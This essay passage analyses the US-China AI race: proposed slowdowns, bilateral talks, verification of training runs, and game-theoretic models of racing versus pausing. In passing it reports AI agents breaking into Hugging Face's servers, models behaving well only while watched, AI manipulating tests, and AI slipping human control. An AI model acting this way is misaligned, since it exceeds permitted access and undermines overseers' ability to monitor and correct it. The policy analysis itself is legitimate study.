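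Other Chinese writers come closer to setting conditions on development. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, asked leading companies to proceed with caution, but ruled out refusing to develop AI. In *What Kind of Artificial General Intelligence Do We Need?*, Fan Yaolin (2026), a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, argues that people who chase benchmarks and people who call for a pause both make the mistake of debating how far and how fast to push AI before asking whether anyone can observe and constrain it. Fan doesn't trust plans to build such AI first and add guardrails afterwards, because a model may behave well only while it detects monitoring.

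Guangming's *How Do We Set Boundaries for AI Agents?* (2026) lists four limits proposed in November by Fang Binxing, the engineer best known for building China's internet censorship system. AI may plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it may not rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, set up its own cycle of expansion, or widen its own permissions.

Fang's second limit resembles one that Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. Participants include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu; Geoffrey Hinton; Stuart Russell; and Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists stated that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without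 explicit human approval and help. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement has a similar purpose. The scientists can't commit their governments, but their statement shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a specific limit.

### The drive to lead

Beijing's economic policy goes in the other direction. *What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger* (Yang Jianlei, 2026), published in a sister journal of *Qiushi*, describes how China could use its "whole-nation system", the central direction of money and talent towards a national goal, to move from following in AI to leading. Yang acknowledges that China lacks enough advanced training chips and tends to improve other people's inventions, but sees foreign restrictions as an incentive to develop alternatives. The plan makes no allowance for waiting.

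Chinese companies are also openly pursuing the kind of AI that made Amodei want to slow down. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that Alibaba publicly embraced superintelligence in the autumn of 2025. By June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI, Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) reports. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes a route to self-improving AI that researchers from leading universities and technology companies published in September as "The Last AI Built by Humans". Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

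*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, calls self-improvement a critical path to human-level AI but has also warned that it creates new risks for human oversight. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they have less reason than Amodei to fear what self-improvement leads to, and a warning from American rivals is unlikely to change their minds.

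China's government was openly suspicious of the American pacing plan. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, responded by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Commentators Qi interviewed for the *Global Times* thought that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

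This is the race argument from China's side, and it has some basis. In his essay, Amodei asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation, and offered Beijing an agreement only as the third step. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan was meant to preserve an American lead. The hostile reaction is therefore good evidence of how China would treat a slowdown that came with new restrictions, but little evidence of how it would treat an offer made to both sides on equal terms.

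### What the talks have produced

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement is a political statement with no inspections or penalties, but it is the clearest limit on AI that both countries have put in writing.

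Talks between the two countries' leaders resumed in 2026. After a summit in Beijing in May, Trump spoke of "possibly working together for guardrails". When reporters asked which guardrails, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". But Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

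At the September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and the hotline for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the hotline, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents count or what each side would have to tell the other.

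Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their accounts differ. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump spoke there against global regulation because it could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent added that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

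China's official account of the meeting, in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes neither agreement. In it, Xi asks for more communication and coordination on AI risks, and Trump asks for cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". It also doesn't mention a session of the new dialogue, and it is unclear whether the dialogue met by its November deadline. The dispute over AI chips and export controls was still unresolved when the leaders parted, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

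None of these agreements binds either country to limit what its companies build. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes bold joint action difficult. Gewirtz and Sheehan, in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), also think that neither country is ready to slow down, though they see plenty for the two to discuss. But the American president publicly rejected global rules in 2026, so the talks can't show that China is the one blocking them.

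### What each side could check

Under a mutual limit, each country would need a way to check that the other was keeping it. The largest training runs are the easiest to check because they need so much hardware. Training a frontier model might take 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. On 100,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the run would take about three months. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see a building that size, and suppliers have records of its chips and grid connection.

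A cheat could hide 1,000 such chips in an ordinary warehouse, but the same run would then take 24 years. But Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the same chips could match that run's performance in under a year. Inspectors would also struggle to detect better algorithms, stolen model parameters, or a permitted data centre that runs thousands of AI agents on forbidden research. A limit on training runs alone would therefore miss much of the danger of recursive self-improvement.

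In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect AI training runs. Chips would store occasional fingerprints of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. Governments would track chip sales to prevent training on unregistered hardware. Nobody has tried this between rival states, and the record could expose trade secrets unless both countries trusted the equipment used to check it.

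Draft agreements differ greatly in how much they would restrict. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, 1/300 of the run described above. It would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the cap. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. These rules would deal with the hidden warehouse, but they would mean a near-total halt and very intrusive inspection.

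Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, suggests something closer to pacing. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI or more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, and would slow or stop specified work when those signs appeared. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that both sides have an interest in keeping the agreement.

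Her point can be put as a calculation. Let *G* be what a country gains if it cheats unnoticed, *L* what it loses if the other side finds out, and *p* the chance of discovery. A country should expect to lose by cheating if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently if *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is four times the gain, a detection rate above 20% is enough. The argument weakens if a government expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest permanently, because *G* would then seem enormous and no likely penalty would match it. Discovery also has to come early enough for the other side to respond.

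Rivals have both broken and kept arms control agreements. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which had strict inspections, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles between them, though they were still enemies when they signed it. An agreement on AI would be harder to verify, because AI experiments are harder to count than missiles.

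China would have reasons to refuse even a well-designed limit. Foreign inspectors in its data centres could be spies, and a freeze might leave it permanently behind. But China has far less compute than America, so it might accept because an unrestricted race may leave it further behind than a freeze would. Beijing would probably ask for looser export controls in return, whereas Amodei wants tighter ones.

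## Is losing to China worse than an uncontrolled race?

The answer depends on how bad each outcome would be, and on how much an American slowdown would change the chance of each. Most people who fear a Chinese victory expect AI to become powerful enough for its first owner to dominate every rival. But AI that powerful would also be extremely dangerous if nobody could control it, so the same expectation is also a reason to think racing is reckless. The claim that losing to China is worse is most convincing if China would build the same AI anyway and take less care.

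### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a technological lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost over 3,000.

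Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI rapidly improves itself, a few months might be enough, and the leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. A dictator with this power might rule forever, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

He also argues that a lead makes AI safer. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months at a dangerous moment to work on controlling its AI, while a country only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety". Once America was certain to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules. He thinks an earlier treaty would collapse, because either side could secretly break it and win within months.

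Dario Amodei proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The coalition would also share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" human-level AI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*).

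All of this assumes that AI is very different from earlier technologies. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity "race", but the balance of power didn't change and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is like electricity, America would lose some money and influence by coming second, which is a weak reason to accept a risk of catastrophe.

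Even very powerful AI might not let its owner dominate a rival that was only slightly behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that dominance may require a lead of many steps in capability, and that rivals can stay close by stealing or distilling the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. Most evaluators report an American lead of four to eight months, well short of Aschenbrenner's two years, so by his own reasoning America has little lead to use.

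### Why critics think everyone could lose

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, disputes the idea that competition leaves no choice. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he answered the claims that rivalry forces countries to put capability first and that treaties are impractical. On 23 September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that the race is "the product of choices" by AI companies, that everyone loses it, and that no country can contain the danger alone (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

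Bengio wants countries to agree that nobody may build AI that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train and, later, safe to release. They would need a licence, as in aviation or nuclear energy. They would also have to carry liability insurance and report every security incident.

His argument is stronger for a shared limit than for a slowdown by America alone. If no country can contain the danger by itself, American restraint can't remove it either. Like David Sacks, he says the companies could slow down if they wanted to, but he warns against counting on it.

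The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's plan is against America's own security interests. He and others call the contest a "suicide race", because whoever first builds an AI that nobody can control can't control it either. It makes no difference who finishes first if the race will produce that kind of AI, but if people might be able to control it, the race is a gamble, and whether it is worth running depends on the odds. In 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared relying on such AI never arriving to driving towards a cliff and assuming that "we're bound to run out of gas before we get there".

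Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' main assumptions and argue that these assumptions defeat the case for racing. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and every government knows it, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it succeeded. America could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could try to hide the project, but that would be hard given the electricity and hardware needed. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but in a race that close America would have no time for caution.

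The same assumptions make a loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. Faster improvement leaves less time to learn how to control each new system. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled superintelligence could end American democracy, because the company or agency in charge of it could overpower the rest of the country. This weakens the premise about stakes, because its supporters usually compare a Chinese victory with an American one that leaves the United States as free as it is now.

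Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, group the dangers into being overtaken, war and loss of control. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. But rivals may misjudge each other's AI, so each could go to war expecting to win. The risk of war would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

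They also think Aschenbrenner expects too much of the American government. It would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, force China to accept its terms, and then still want safety rules. In September 2026, Amodei asked America to use part of its lead for safety, much as Aschenbrenner had recommended. Trump refused, which supports their doubt that the government would want such rules. But their claim that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" looks weaker now that Chinese companies are openly working on AI that improves itself.

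### What supporters of racing reply

Some supporters, including Trump, think a loss of control is very unlikely. AI researchers are less confident. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 2,700 of them in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction. These figures are guesses about an unprecedented event, but they make it hard to treat the risk as zero.

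Others argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI also slows the work of making it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. And if tests show that a system is dangerous, the result is useful only to a developer that can stop.

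A harder objection is that a careless rival could cause the catastrophe anyway. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal American models and then reach superintelligence first by taking fewer precautions. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this fear would justify racing. America believes its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If America considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will race.

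They argue that both countries would prefer a world in which neither races, and that each would do better to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* points on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11%.

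Whether racing is the better choice depends heavily on the points assigned to each outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the racers' view. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, racing is better whatever the other country does. They then lower a mutual race to 1 point, because of the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate. Racing is still never the worse choice. If the other country holds back, a country gets 3 points whether it races or not, and if the other country races, it gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back.

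Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes the other side more likely to do so by convincing it that it has to keep up. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that presenting AI as a struggle for national security helps to create the dangerous world it describes. These arguments are a good reason to offer China a deal before racing, but they don't help much if China refuses.

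### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

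A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Enmity therefore puts a number on the premise about stakes. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0.4, it is 40% as bad.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, so it can expect roughly *s* − *Δ* points. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, the leader's lead divided by enmity. If the leader's safety is any higher, the second team will try to overtake it, so the leader sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

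With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Doubling the lead also raises safety, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a larger lead allows more caution, but halving the enmity raises it just as much. Leaders who tell each other that losing would be as bad as extinction increase enmity, and this makes extinction more likely.

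Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), again capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five choose 0.2. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts and has less reason to avoid them. But when teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risks. If capability matters enough, adding teams then makes the race safer because a weak team is less likely to win.

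The model is highly simplified. Teams can't make agreements, steal from each other or go to war, and they all feel the same enmity. The race happens once, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The model measures the lead on the same scale as safety, so it can't be used to estimate how safe an eight-month lead would be.

Roussel and colleagues let two countries choose between racing, with a 15% chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, and a pause that removes the danger. A pause in their model slows a country but doesn't take it out of the race, so it is closer to pacing than to a full stop. Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with losing safely, before a country should choose caution. Both harms are measured from a safe victory. If the winner takes everything, and the uncertainty about the technology is at the low setting they use (0.1), the results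 are as follows:

| Situation | A country should pause if the other pauses | A country should pause even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal countries | Catastrophe is at least 2.6 times as bad as losing | At least 9.9 times as bad |
| Leader, with a lead of 0.2 | Always | At least 2.4 times as bad |
| Follower, 0.2 behind | At least 4.6 times as bad | At least 17.4 times as bad |

If a catastrophe is three times as bad as losing, the leader should pause while the follower races. Supporters of the race argument fear this outcome, but the leader still wins 62% of the time and prefers it to racing. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as losing, the follower should pause as well.

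### When slowing down is the worse choice

A decision about a particular safety measure needs four numbers. Slowing down is the worse choice only if:

**added chance of losing × harm of losing > reduction in the chance of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe**

The chance of catastrophe has to include catastrophes that China causes. How bad each harm would be is partly a moral judgement, and people have disagreed about similar judgements before. Some Americans in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view about the first atomic test, saying it was better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". If a dictatorship backed by superintelligence would last forever, as Aschenbrenner fears, the two harms are closer in severity than the ones Compton compared.

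Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown raises the chance of a decisive Chinese victory from 10% to 25% and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 10%. Suppose also that a catastrophe is five times as bad as losing. If the harm of losing is 1, slowing down adds 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 in expected harm from losing and removes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 in expected harm from catastrophe, so it is the better choice. Not slowing down would be better if a catastrophe were less than three times as bad as losing.

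A careless rival can also reverse the result. If China raced so recklessly that an American slowdown cut the chance of catastrophe only to 13%, the benefit would be 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, and America should keep racing. If the slowdown put a less careful country in front and made catastrophe more likely overall, slowing down would be the wrong choice however bad a catastrophe was. Chinese companies' poor safety grades are some reason to worry about this, but two American companies did no better, so an American victory wouldn't guarantee a careful winner.

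An agreement with China shifts the numbers the other way. If both countries slowed down and the chance of a Chinese victory rose by only 2 percentage points, that would raise the expected loss by 0.02. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would lower it by 0.05, which more than offsets the increase.
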